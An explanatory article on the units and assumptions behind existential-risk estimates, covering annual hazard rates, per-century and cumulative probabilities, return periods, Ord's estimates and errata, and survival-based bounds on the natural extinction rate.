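# Units for expressing existential risk: annual hazard rates, per-century risk and cumulative probabilities

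## What a figure for existential risk has to specify

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the chance that one happens. Philosophers, forecasters and scientists who study particular hazards publish estimates of it as a chance per year, a chance per century, a chance before some date, or a chance assuming that something else happens first. These all look like ordinary percentages or odds, and people often compare them as though they measured the same thing.

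One widely quoted figure comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, put the total existential risk over the next hundred years, meaning the chance of at least one existential catastrophe from any cause, at 1 in 6. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he called this his best guess at the chance that humanity "fails to make it through this century with our potential intact". To use that number, or to set another one beside it, a reader needs to know:

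1. which outcome it counts, and from which causes;
2. when the period starts and ends, and at what moment the catastrophe counts as having happened;
3. what it assumes about other events, such as a war or the arrival of a technology;
4. what it assumes about how people will respond to the danger;
5. whether somebody counted it from a record of past events or arrived at it by judgement.

### The outcome and its causes

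The usual definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which counts outcomes that either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom called disasters from which humanity could eventually recover endurable, though not acceptable. His examples were a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. An existential disaster must therefore do permanent damage, and a very large death toll is not enough by itself.

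Extinction alone would also be a poor definition. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anybody does, if only because the universe will run down. An extinction at the very end of that span would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions, which is why Bostrom's definition in his later paper *Existential Risk* includes the word "premature". Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a form with little or no value.

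Other writers set the threshold at lesser disasters. *Climate Endgame*, a paper on the worst outcomes of global warming, defines societal collapse by political fragmentation or state failure together with rapid losses that are enduring but need not be permanent. It uses "global catastrophic risk" only for the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a forecasting project whose scale of disasters runs from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that existential risk can be either a subset of global catastrophic risk or a synonym for it. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) surveyed 67 published claims and deliberately used "existential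 risk" for everything from extinction to any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with extinction. They warn that the studies behind those claims set different thresholds of severity, and that some set none.

Suppose a forecaster considering only pandemics imagines 10,000 ways the next hundred years could go, all equally likely in her view. In 1,000 of them a pandemic kills at least a tenth of humanity. Civilisation collapses in 100 of those 1,000. In 10 of those 100 it never recovers, in one case because nobody is left alive. Asked for "the risk from pandemics", she could honestly answer 10% (a tenth of humanity dies), 1% (civilisation collapses), 0.1% (existential catastrophe) or 0.01% (extinction). The highest answer is a thousand times the lowest, though all four follow from the same beliefs.

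The four outcomes nest this neatly because the example leaves out dystopia. A permanent dystopia could come about without anyone dying, so the figure for existential catastrophe from a hazard can in principle be higher than the figure for that hazard killing a tenth of humanity.

People who repeat Ord's figure often change its outcome from existential catastrophe to extinction. The introduction that Wiblin and colleagues wrote for their own interview gives humanity a 1 in 6 chance of "being extinguished this century". The article *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* refers to extinction in its headline but attributes to Ord a figure for "existential catastrophe" in its text. Ord's own looser phrasing probably contributes. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he spoke of the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years". The size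 of the error depends on how much of the 1 in 6 Ord assigns to futures in which people survive, which can't be worked out from the number alone.

A figure has to specify the causes it covers as carefully as the outcomes. Ord's table gives 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA could not tell what that category covered. It might include only systems that do not try to follow their operators' instructions or values, or it might also include systems that faithfully obey a malicious operator or that destabilise nuclear strategy as a by-product of ordinary use. If Ord meant the narrow reading and thought the other cases dangerous too, his estimate for all AI risk would be higher than 1 in 10.

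### The period and the assumptions

A figure can depend as much on its end date as on the outcome it covers. In the project Harford describes, AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

The dates for Ord's figure are easy to get slightly wrong. His table covers the hundred years from 2020 to 2120, whereas "this century", the phrase he used in the interview, would normally end in 2100. When a reader of *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* asked what else could be compared with the table, MichaelA pointed to an informal survey from 2008, but noted that it covered extinction or smaller disasters rather than existential catastrophe and that it stopped at 2100.

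The start date also changes when people quote an old figure as if it were current. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed what had changed in the largest risks but gave no new numbers, on the grounds that the old ones were rounded and none had moved far. Someone who quotes 1 in 6 today for "the next hundred years" has moved the whole window forward by more than six years, to a period for which Ord did not make that estimate.

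A figure also has to specify when a catastrophe counts as having happened. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he dates it to the loss of humanity's potential, not to the deaths. For an asteroid, that is the last moment when a deflection programme or a stockpile of food could still have worked. For climate change, it is the point of no return, even if the collapse comes a few centuries later. His 1 in 6 therefore includes some futures in which people are still alive and civilisation is still standing in 2120. A forecaster who counted deaths as of that date would exclude those futures.

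Six terms cover most of the ways a figure can relate to time and to assumptions. The mortality of a woman who turns 60 today can illustrate each of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | The chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet | Her chance of dying per year, given that she is still alive: low at 60, much higher at 90 |
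| Period risk | The chance of catastrophe within one stated unit of time, such as a century, given survival to its start | The chance that she dies in her seventies, given that she reaches 70 |
| Cumulative probability | The chance that the catastrophe happens at any time between now and a stated date | The chance that she dies before her 80th birthday |
| Survival probability | One minus the cumulative probability | The chance that she reaches her 80th birthday |
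| Conditional estimate | A probability that assumes some other event or policy | The chance that she dies before 80 if she goes on smoking |
| Unconditional estimate | A probability that averages over all the ways the future may go, including how people respond | The chance that she dies before 80, allowing for the chance that she quits |

Period risk and cumulative probability are easy to confuse because they are the same number for a period that starts now, as with Ord's 1 in 6. They differ for any later period. A period risk for the twenty-third century is conditional on humanity reaching the year 2200 without a catastrophe, while a cumulative probability up to 2300 also includes the risk of a catastrophe before 2200.

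The wording of an estimate often leaves unclear whether it is conditional or unconditional. "The existential risk from nuclear war" could mean the chance that a nuclear war breaks out this century and causes an existential catastrophe, or the chance that a nuclear war would cause one if it broke out. The second, conditional figure is larger unless war is certain, and it may be much larger if war is unlikely.

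A figure for existential risk also has to either assume how much people will do to reduce the risk or average over the possibilities. Ord's total is unconditional and already allows for the efforts he expects people to make. Beard and colleagues generally take risk assessments to assume "business as usual", with people mitigating risk about as much as they did at the time of the assessment. They suspect that this assumption generally overstates future risk, though they add that economic development may raise it by making global systems more fragile.

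### Frequency and degree of belief

Nobody can rerun the next century to test an estimate of its existential risk, the way they could roll a fair die a few hundred times to test whether it has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on a three.

Beard and colleagues distinguish two notions of probability. A frequentist probability is based on how often events of some kind have occurred in past observations. A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior belief about an event and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it as new evidence arrives. The resulting probability is subjective, but whoever holds it has to give reasons that others can dispute. Beard and colleagues find that the Bayesian notion dominates the study of existential risk, while frequentist claims are more common in areas such as public health. They also observe that the prior matters unusually much in this field. In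 most sciences, evidence soon corrects a rough prior, but there is little evidence about human extinction.

Each day happens only once, but a weather forecaster's probabilities can still be tested. As *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* explains, one can collect all the days for which a forecaster announced a 1 in 6 chance of rain and see whether it rained on about a sixth of them. Statisticians call this match between forecasts and outcomes calibration. There is no such collection of existential catastrophes to check. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague experts by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, but remarks that this is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is the death of all humans. Betting fails for a similar reason. Bostrom meant by probability a "best current subjective estimate" and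 suggested market odds as an illustration, except that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there is no chance of collecting.

Some of the figures are based partly on measured frequencies. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth in an average century, based on astronomers' surveys of the sky. To turn this chance of an impact into a chance of existential catastrophe, somebody has to judge whether people could deflect the asteroid, whether stored food would last, and whether enough survivors could rebuild, and there is no record to count from for any of these. The figure for even one of the best-understood hazards is therefore partly a count and partly an opinion. Ord says that he tried to keep the two apart in his book by putting the scientists' numbers in the discussion of each hazard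 and his own subjective estimates separately in the table. Few readers who see a single number in a headline can see that division. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues, in discussing AI risk, that people trust a risk expressed as a number more than one described in words because most probabilities come from some grounded method, even though a probability can be a guess.

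Ord argues that numbers are still better than words. A "serious" risk could be one in a million, which he compares to the risk of dying on a drive to the shops and considers enough to justify a seatbelt, or it could be thousands of times higher. But he asks readers to take only the order of magnitude (the nearest power of ten) from his numbers. In the caption to his table, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he adds that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

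A commenter on that essay worked out that these two cautions are nearly equivalent. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between neighbouring powers of ten is a factor of √10, or about 3.16, from each. Any probability between about 1 in 316 and 1 in 3,160 therefore rounds to 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's figure for nuclear war. MichaelA thought even this level of precision was surprisingly confident for such a topic, and suspected that the number of zeros might still be in doubt after a decade of work. On either view, an estimate of 1 in 8 would be too close to Ord's 1 in 6 to count as a disagreement, if both covered the same outcome and dates.

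## Converting between annual, per-century and cumulative probabilities

Ord's 1 in 6 is the chance of existential catastrophe over a hundred years. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, used a 0.1% chance of human extinction per year. Even leaving aside the difference in outcome, comparing the two risks requires converting one figure to the other's unit of time. This is easy if the hazard rate is known and stays the same from year to year.

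### Formulas for a constant rate

Let r be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, given that none has happened before it. Humanity then has a chance of 1 − r of getting through the first year. To get through two years it has to survive the first and then the second, which has a chance of (1 − r) × (1 − r). Over n years the survival probability is (1 − r)^n, so:

cumulative probability over n years = 1 − (1 − r)^n

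The same formula works for any unit of time. The philosopher David Thorstad uses centuries in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, where he considers a future of a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even if the risk were only one in a million per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long.

A catastrophe can happen at any moment, so a second version of the formula treats time as continuous. Let h be the hazard rate per year. Cut each year into m equal slices, with a chance of h/m that the catastrophe happens in any one slice. The chance of surviving t years is then (1 − h/m)^(mt). As the slices get thinner, this expression approaches exp(−ht), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −ht. So:

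cumulative probability over t years = 1 − exp(−ht)

Both formulas also run backwards. If P is the cumulative probability and ln is the natural logarithm:

annual probability: r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

hazard rate: h = −ln(1 − P) / t

Ord's 1 in 6 over a hundred years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18%, though he did not claim that the risk is the same every year. This is nearly twice the Stern Review's 0.1% a year. Dividing 1 in 6 by a hundred gives 0.167%, which is slightly too low, because a risk of 0.167% a year gives 15.4% over a century, not 16.7%.

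The hazard rate h and the annual probability r are different quantities, although they are often so close that the difference doesn't matter. A rate can be an average of six floods a year, but no probability can exceed 100%. Australian Rainfall and Runoff's *New ARR Probability Terminology*, a guide for flood engineers, matches the two in a table. An average of two events a year corresponds to an 86.47% chance of at least one in a given year, and an average of one a year to 63.21%. At an average of 0.01 a year, the chance is 1.00%, the same as the rate. The two differ because frequent events sometimes happen more than once in a year, and each repeat adds to the number of events but not to the number of years with an event. With rare events this almost never happens.

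The annual probability of an existential catastrophe is lower than the annual hazard rate, h, because the catastrophe can happen only once, so one in March removes the risk for the rest of that year. The probability is lower than the rate by a fraction of about h/2. A rate of 10% a year gives an annual probability of 9.5%, and a rate of 1% gives 0.995%. Below 1% a year, the two are close enough to treat as equal.

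### When multiplying by the number of years is good enough

The table converts five annual probabilities with the first formula. Each number in brackets is the annual risk multiplied by the number of years.

| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.010% (0.01%) | 0.100% (0.1%) | 0.995% (1%) |
| 0.01% | 0.100% (0.1%) | 0.995% (1%) | 9.52% (10%) |
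| 0.1% | 0.996% (1%) | 9.52% (10%) | 63.2% (100%) |
| 1% | 9.56% (10%) | 63.4% (100%) | 99.996% (1,000%) |
| 5% | 40.1% (50%) | 99.4% (500%) | almost exactly 100% (5,000%) |

Multiplying the annual probability by the number of years works well when the result is small, but greatly overstates the risk when it is large. At 0.1% a year, it gives 10% a century instead of the correct 9.5%, an error most people would ignore. At 1% a year, it gives 100% instead of 63%.

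Multiplying a 1% annual risk by 100 years overstates the risk over the century because it counts many futures as lost more than once. If there are 10,000 equally likely futures, catastrophe ends 100 of them in the first year and 99 of the remaining 9,900 in the second. By the hundredth year, just under 3,700 remain, and only about 37 of those end. The losses over the century total about 6,340, but multiplication subtracts 100 every year and gives 10,000.

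Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years overstates the cumulative probability. As a rule of thumb, the proportional error is about half the product, so a product of 10% is too high by about a twentieth, and a product of 20% by about a tenth (the correct figure is 18%). A product of 100% is only 1.6 times the correct figure. Ord warned that his estimates could be out by a factor of 3, so the error from multiplying is tolerable when comparing similarly rough estimates, provided the product is no more than 100%.

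Multiplying an annual risk of 1% by 100 years gives a survival probability of zero for the century. Humanity's actual chance of surviving the century at that rate is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the error from multiplying is too large when estimating survival probability.

### Return period, waiting time and half-life

Scientists who study natural hazards often give a return period, the average time between events of a given size, instead of a rate or a probability. If the rate is constant, the return period is one divided by the annual rate, so a rate of 1% a year means a return period of 100 years. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the expected time until an eruption of at least a given size. This definition also makes sense for an existential catastrophe, which can happen only once and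 so leaves no interval between events to measure.

At the constant rate that matches Ord's 1 in 6 per century, the mean waiting time is about 550 years. The University of Birmingham quotes Lara Mani, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as putting the chance of a magnitude 7 volcanic eruption in the next hundred years at one in six, which also converts to one about every 550 years. The eruption figure is roughly an average over events that left traces in ice cores, while the figure for Ord's risk only restates his judgement about one century.

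Half-life is the time after which the survival probability has fallen to 50%. It equals ln 2 divided by the hazard rate, or about 0.69 of the mean waiting time. At 0.1% a year, the mean waiting time is 1,000 years and the half-life is 693 years. At Ord's rate, the half-life is about 380 years. The half-life is shorter than the mean because a few very long waits pull the mean up. For the same reason, there is a 63% chance that the event happens before the mean waiting time and a 5% chance that it takes more than three times as long. The most likely single year for the event is always the coming one, because it can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened before then.

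If the hazard rate h is constant, going many years without the event does not make it any more likely. The chance of surviving s years is exp(−hs), and the chance of surviving s + t years is exp(−h(s + t)). Dividing the second by the first gives exp(−ht), the chance of surviving another t years after surviving s. This chance does not depend on s, a property statisticians call memorylessness.

Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, tested whether volcanic eruptions occur at a constant rate, using 2,550 eruptions sorted into nine classes by size. Within each class, the gaps between eruptions fitted the exponential pattern that a constant rate predicts. He concluded that no eruption is ever "overdue" on a global scale, whether the last one of its size happened a day ago or a million years ago. The finding does not extend to any single volcano, and data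 on the largest eruptions are sparse, with fewer than 30 recorded in about two million years.

That scarcity shows in the published return periods for eruptions in the largest class, often called super-eruptions:

- Rougier and colleagues estimate 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000. The central figure converts to a chance of about 0.6% per century.
- Papale's rate works out at about 78,000 years, or 0.13% per century.
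- *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (2004) gives a 1% chance of an eruption within a period that might be as short as 460 years or as long as 7,200. The inverse formula turns this into return periods from 46,000 to 716,000 years, or between 0.2% and 0.014% per century.

The three do not measure size in quite the same way, but their return periods differ by a factor of up to about 40, while using the exact formula instead of multiplying changes each of these per-century figures by less than 1% of its value. The formula matters over longer periods. The 2004 paper also estimates a minimum of about 1.4 such eruptions per million years and a chance of at least 75% that one happens in the next million, whereas multiplying would give 140%.

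### The "100-year flood"

Most people know return periods from floods. *100-Year Flood* (Holmes and Dinicola, 2010) traces the American standard to the 1960s, when the federal government based its flood insurance programme on the flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Officials thought this level struck a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. Because such a flood has a return period of 100 years, it became known as the "100-year flood".

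If the rate is constant, a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening each year, regardless of when the last one occurred. People who read the term as a timetable may wrongly think that a town is safe for 99 years after such a flood, or that one is due after a century without any. The average is one per century, but a given century has a 37% chance of no such flood, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more.

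People also misread the figure over shorter and longer periods. *What Are Flood Maps?*, a training page from the US disaster agency FEMA, puts the chance of a 100-year flood during a 30-year mortgage at 26% for a house on the edge of the flood zone. EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* warns against mistaking the 1% annual chance for the chance over the whole century.

Official guidance has been moving away from return periods. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Glossary* recommends stating rarity as an annual exceedance probability (AEP), the chance that rainfall exceeds a given level in any one year. It cites the older complaint that people take a return period to mean that events are regularly spaced, or to mean the time left until the next one. *Australian Rainfall and Runoff* discourages recurrence intervals for similar reasons and asks engineers to write "1% AEP" instead.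 The US Geological Survey is also changing its wording, but its *Floods* acknowledges that the old terms made it easy to see that a 100-year flood is bigger than a 25-year flood.

Rougier and colleagues make a similar complaint about volcanoes. They prefer to publish the annual probability because they think "1,000 years" can give non-experts a very misleading impression, even though it seems friendlier than "a probability of 0.001". The case is stronger for existential risk. A mean waiting time of 550 years means a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe in the first hundred years, though it sounds like several centuries of safety.

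### How one slip spreads

Ord made a mistake of this kind in *The Precipice* by correctly converting a wrong number. The book gave the frequency of eruptions as large as Toba, in Indonesia, as 1 in 80,000 years. Its *Errata* corrects this to 1 in 800,000 years, a figure that was already in one of the book's endnotes. Few readers would have found the wrong figure odd, since Toba itself erupted roughly 73,000 years ago.

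The missing zero made the per-century probability ten times too high. The figure of 1 in 80,000 years became 1 in 800 per century, which appeared twice in the book's table of eruptions and should have been 1 in 8,000. The error also affected two comparisons in the text. Ord had written that a civilisation-threatening catastrophe in the next century was about 100 times more likely to come from a supervolcano than from asteroids and comets combined, and he corrected this to "more than ten times". He had also written that the probabilities for large stellar explosions were at least 3,000 times lower than those for supervolcanic eruptions, and the better figure is 300.

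Ord's estimate of existential risk from supervolcanoes, about 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years, did not change, because he had derived it from the correct frequency. But a reader of the uncorrected book could have thought him far more optimistic about surviving another Toba-sized eruption than his own numbers imply. If all the risk came from eruptions of that size, the uncorrected frequency of one per 800 centuries would mean that about 8% of them would cause an existential catastrophe, while the corrected frequency of one per 8,000 centuries would mean 80%. Both percentages would be lower if smaller eruptions accounted for part of the risk.

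Misreading a per-century probability as an annual one overstates a small risk by a factor of about 100. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from supervolcanoes is 1 in 10,000 per century. Homo sapiens has existed for roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been constant over that time, the expected number of existential catastrophes from supervolcanoes would be 0.2, so it is not very surprising that none has happened. Somebody who misread the figure as 1 in 10,000 per year would expect 20 and might reject the estimate as absurd. Stating the period next to every probability helps prevent this mistake.

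### The two assumptions

Every conversion in this section assumes a constant rate. This is only an approximation even for river floods, because the USGS recalculates the size of the 1% flood when dams or new towns change how water flows through a river basin. Rougier and colleagues assume a constant rate for the largest eruptions, on the grounds that there is no evidence of any change over the past 100,000 years. Nobody can make that argument for hazards that people create, some of which did not exist a century ago. One commenter on Thorstad's essay objected to his constant-rate formula because they thought it quite possible that humanity is in a short dangerous period that will be followed by a much safer one.

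The formulas also assume that the rate is known. Hydrologists want at least ten years of measurements before they estimate a rate for a river, and they revise it as more data come in. Rougier and colleagues' 95% interval for the return period of super-eruptions converts to a risk of 0.2% to 1.9% per century. Converting only their central estimate would not show that the true rate could be about three times higher or lower.

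## The natural background rate and the evidence that it is low

The natural background rate is the hazard rate from causes that do not depend on human activity, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked from how long humans have already survived, which reflects every natural hazard at once, including undiscovered ones. They chose this over adding up estimates of how likely each natural hazard is to kill everyone, because those estimates are very uncertain and the list of hazards may be incomplete.

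Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues a simple version of the argument. If the natural risk were 1% per century, the chance of Homo sapiens surviving the roughly 2,000 centuries it has existed would be 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 500 million. Unless our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky, the risk they faced was much lower than 1% per century.

### How a survival record limits the rate

Let m be the annual rate of extinction from natural causes, and assume for now that it is constant. Then:

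chance of surviving 200,000 years = exp(−200,000m)

Statisticians call this the likelihood of m, meaning how probable the observed record would be if m were the true rate. A very low rate makes 200,000 years of survival almost certain, and a high one makes it almost impossible. To get an upper bound, choose a likelihood L that seems too low to accept and solve for the rate:

m = −ln(L) / 200,000

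Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do this for two main values of L. If L is one in ten, m is 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year (0.11% per century). If L is one in a million, m is 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% per century). The higher bound is safer because a natural rate above it would mean that humanity had less than a one in a million chance of lasting this long, whereas a rate above the lower bound would mean only that the chance was less than one in ten, which is not so unlikely.

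A likelihood of one in ten is the chance of seeing humanity's survival record if the true rate were 1 in 87,000. It does not mean that there is a 90% chance that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000, because calculating that probability also requires a prior belief about the rate.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. The 200,000-year figure comes from fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia, but a find in Morocco may push the date back to 315,000 years ago. One could also count from the split with the Neanderthals or from the origin of the genus Homo.

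| Record of survival | Bound at a likelihood of one in ten | Bound at a likelihood of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.11% per century) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% per century) |
| 315,000 years (fossils in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 a year (0.07%) | 1 in 23,000 a year (0.44%) |
| 588,000 years (split with the Neanderthals) | 1 in 255,000 a year (0.04%) | 1 in 43,000 a year (0.23%) |
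| 2 million years (origin of Homo) | 1 in 870,000 a year (0.011%) | 1 in 140,000 a year (0.07%) |

The last row gives the lowest figures but relies most on assumption, because it assumes that modern humans face about the same natural risk as much earlier species did. The long record of the genus Homo is also weaker evidence about the risk to a single species, because the genus has included several species and survives as long as any one of them does.

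Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the method also works if the rate varied, in which case it bounds the average over the whole period. But a bound on the average does not rule out a recent increase. If the risk had jumped to 1% per century a thousand years ago, humanity would still have had a 90% chance of surviving those ten centuries, and the 200,000-year record would look the same. The bounds therefore apply only to hazards that have stayed level or declined, which excludes human-made ones.

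They also cover only extinction. Existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, and civilisation did not exist for most of the past 200,000 years. Farming goes back only about 10,000 years. If that is the relevant record, the one in ten standard rules out only rates above 2.3% per century, about twenty times the bound for extinction.

### Ord's table and the 1% figure

Ord's *The Precipice* has a table of natural extinction risk based on the same kind of evidence. Its errata correct an entry in the hardback and trade paperback, changing the best guess based on the lifespan of the genus Homo from 0–0.003% to 0–0.005%. The corrected upper end is 1/20,000, where 20,000 is the number of centuries in two million years. The range starts at zero because a rate of zero best fits a record with no extinctions.

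Ord used the same rule of thumb in his interview when he said that 2,000 centuries of survival suggest a risk below about 1 in 2,000 per century, or 0.05%. This is a looser claim than the bounds in the table above. If the risk were exactly 1 in 2,000, humanity would have had a 37% chance of surviving that long, so survival alone is not enough evidence to reject that rate.

Critch and Krueger (2020) give a much higher figure in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of technical research on AI. They argue that if humans go extinct this century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause, since nature has changed little in 10,000 years and has not wiped us out in that time. They add in passing that a naive use of Laplace's rule of succession would give a natural risk of "at most around 1%" for the next century.

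The rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that something that has never happened in n trials will happen in the next one. Critch and Krueger count 100 centuries, which gives 1/102, or just under 1%. With the 2,000 centuries of Homo sapiens it would be 1/2,002, or 0.05%, and with the 20,000 centuries of the genus it would be 0.005%. The last two figures match those Ord gets by simple division.

The twentyfold gap between 1% and 0.05% comes entirely from where the count starts. Critch and Krueger did not need a tighter figure, because even 1% was low enough for their argument. But 1% is too high to quote as an estimate of the natural background rate, because at a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years.

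### Observers only find surviving histories

Anyone who examines the record of their own species will find that it survived, however dangerous the world is. If humans had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to observe it. The reasoning above treats our survival as though somebody could instead have recorded our extinction, so it is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can observe only cases compatible with their existence.

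*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the problem with a toy model with two quantities, the probability P that a catastrophe happens and the probability Q that humans survive it or still evolve after it. If P is 50% and Q is 10%, then out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have the catastrophe. Observers exist on only 50 of those, but on all 500 of the planets that escaped. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50 have a catastrophe in their past, so the observers would estimate its probability at about 9% when it was really 50%.

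In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply this to published hazard rates. Scientists estimate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars based on how often such events have happened. The paper argues that these frequencies systematically understate the risk of any type of catastrophe that destroys observers or prevents them from existing.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the effect could weaken their bounds. They assumed that after Homo sapiens appeared, humans had to reach a further stage, such as language, writing or science, before they could study their own record. Then they recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, counting only histories in which humans reached that stage before dying out.

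The first model assumes that the stage arrives by chance at a constant rate. If it typically arrives quickly, the bounds barely change. If it typically takes far longer than 200,000 years, the bias is greatest, and the likelihood of a rate m after t years of survival approaches (1 + mt) × exp(−mt) instead of exp(−mt). Even then, the bound at one in ten rises only from 0.11% to 0.19% per century, and the bound at one in a million from 0.7% to 0.83%.

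The bias is this small because, if the extinction rate were very high, the species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so early. Suppose the extinction rate were 1 in 1,000 a year and science took a million years to develop on average. Nearly every species would go extinct before developing science, and the few that did develop it would do so after about 1,000 years on average. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, which is much stronger evidence of a low extinction rate than the mere fact that we exist, which is weak evidence on its own.

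This answer fails if science cannot develop early in a species' history. In the most extreme of their models, science always takes a fixed time to develop. If that time is 200,000 years, every species that studies its own past will find that it has survived at least that long, so the length of its record is no evidence that its extinction rate is low. Two other models, one in which science becomes more likely over time and one in which it requires a sequence of steps, approach this extreme as their parameters make early science less likely.

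Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the fixed-time model implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, they put the chance of surviving for 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million (the formula gives roughly 1 in 500 million). They argue that anybody willing to believe humans were that lucky should also consider the possibility that humans developed science within ten thousand years. Developing science that quickly would be very unlikely, but they think it overconfident to call it less likely than surviving for 200,000 years at that extinction rate.

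They also point to archaeology. Art, ornaments and geometric blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but traces of similar behaviour in parts of Africa go back as far as 164,000 years. If some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timetable can't have been fixed. This is reasonable evidence, but it concerns art and tools, and the time between making ornaments and learning to date fossils might vary much less.

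### Other species and the age of the Earth

A better way around the problem is to use the extinction rates of other mammals, since most of them could have died out without preventing us from existing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. For a single species, that is a 0.0002% to 0.018% chance of extinction per century. Humans are probably safer than a typical mammal from most natural causes, because there are so many of us, we live almost everywhere and we eat almost anything.

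Our closest relatives seem to have died out somewhat sooner than most mammal species. Homo erectus lasted more than 1.7 million years and Homo habilis about 700,000. The median for hominin species is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If we treat those medians as half-lives at a constant extinction rate, the risk is about 0.011% or 0.007% per century. Our own ancestors may have caused some of these extinctions, so not all of that risk may have been natural.

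All these rates are far below the bounds of 0.11% and 0.7% from the 200,000-year record. They give less support to the lowest bound in the table, the 0.011% based on the genus, because the highest mammal estimate is above it and the hominin median is about equal to it.

Past catastrophes give another check. Counting the lesser ones, there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. The floods of lava that geologists link to several of them are about as rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found only one potential cause of extinction whose frequency came near their bounds, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres, which Rougier and colleagues estimate happen once every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say this rate exceeds their bound of 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly below that bound, though well above the one of 1 in 87,000.

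That is a problem only if such eruptions usually kill everyone, and the evidence from Toba suggests that they don't. Some researchers think the human population crashed at around the time of the eruption, but the theory is disputed, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. The other great apes are more informative, because we could have studied the question even if they had died out. Most show no population crash at that time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

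None of these checks works for a catastrophe that destroys the whole planet, because it would also destroy the apes and fossils they rely on. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) consider such catastrophes, including vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They point out that four billion years of life on Earth do not by themselves rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years and that ours has been extremely lucky.

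For several of these hazards, there is evidence beyond Earth. Astronomers can measure how often asteroids hit and stars explode. If some process turned planets into black holes or lumps of exotic matter, we might expect it to have struck another planet in the solar system, but all the planets from Mercury to Neptune have escaped it for 4.6 billion years. Vacuum decay is different because its destruction would travel as fast as light, so observers would see an undamaged sky until it reached them.

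To limit that risk, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start with an estimate, from simulations, of how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang.
2. Multiply the number for each formation time t by exp(−t/τ), the chance that a region of space is still intact at that time if catastrophes come every τ years on average.
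3. Rescale the result so that it adds up to 100%. This gives the formation dates that observers should expect to find for their own planets.

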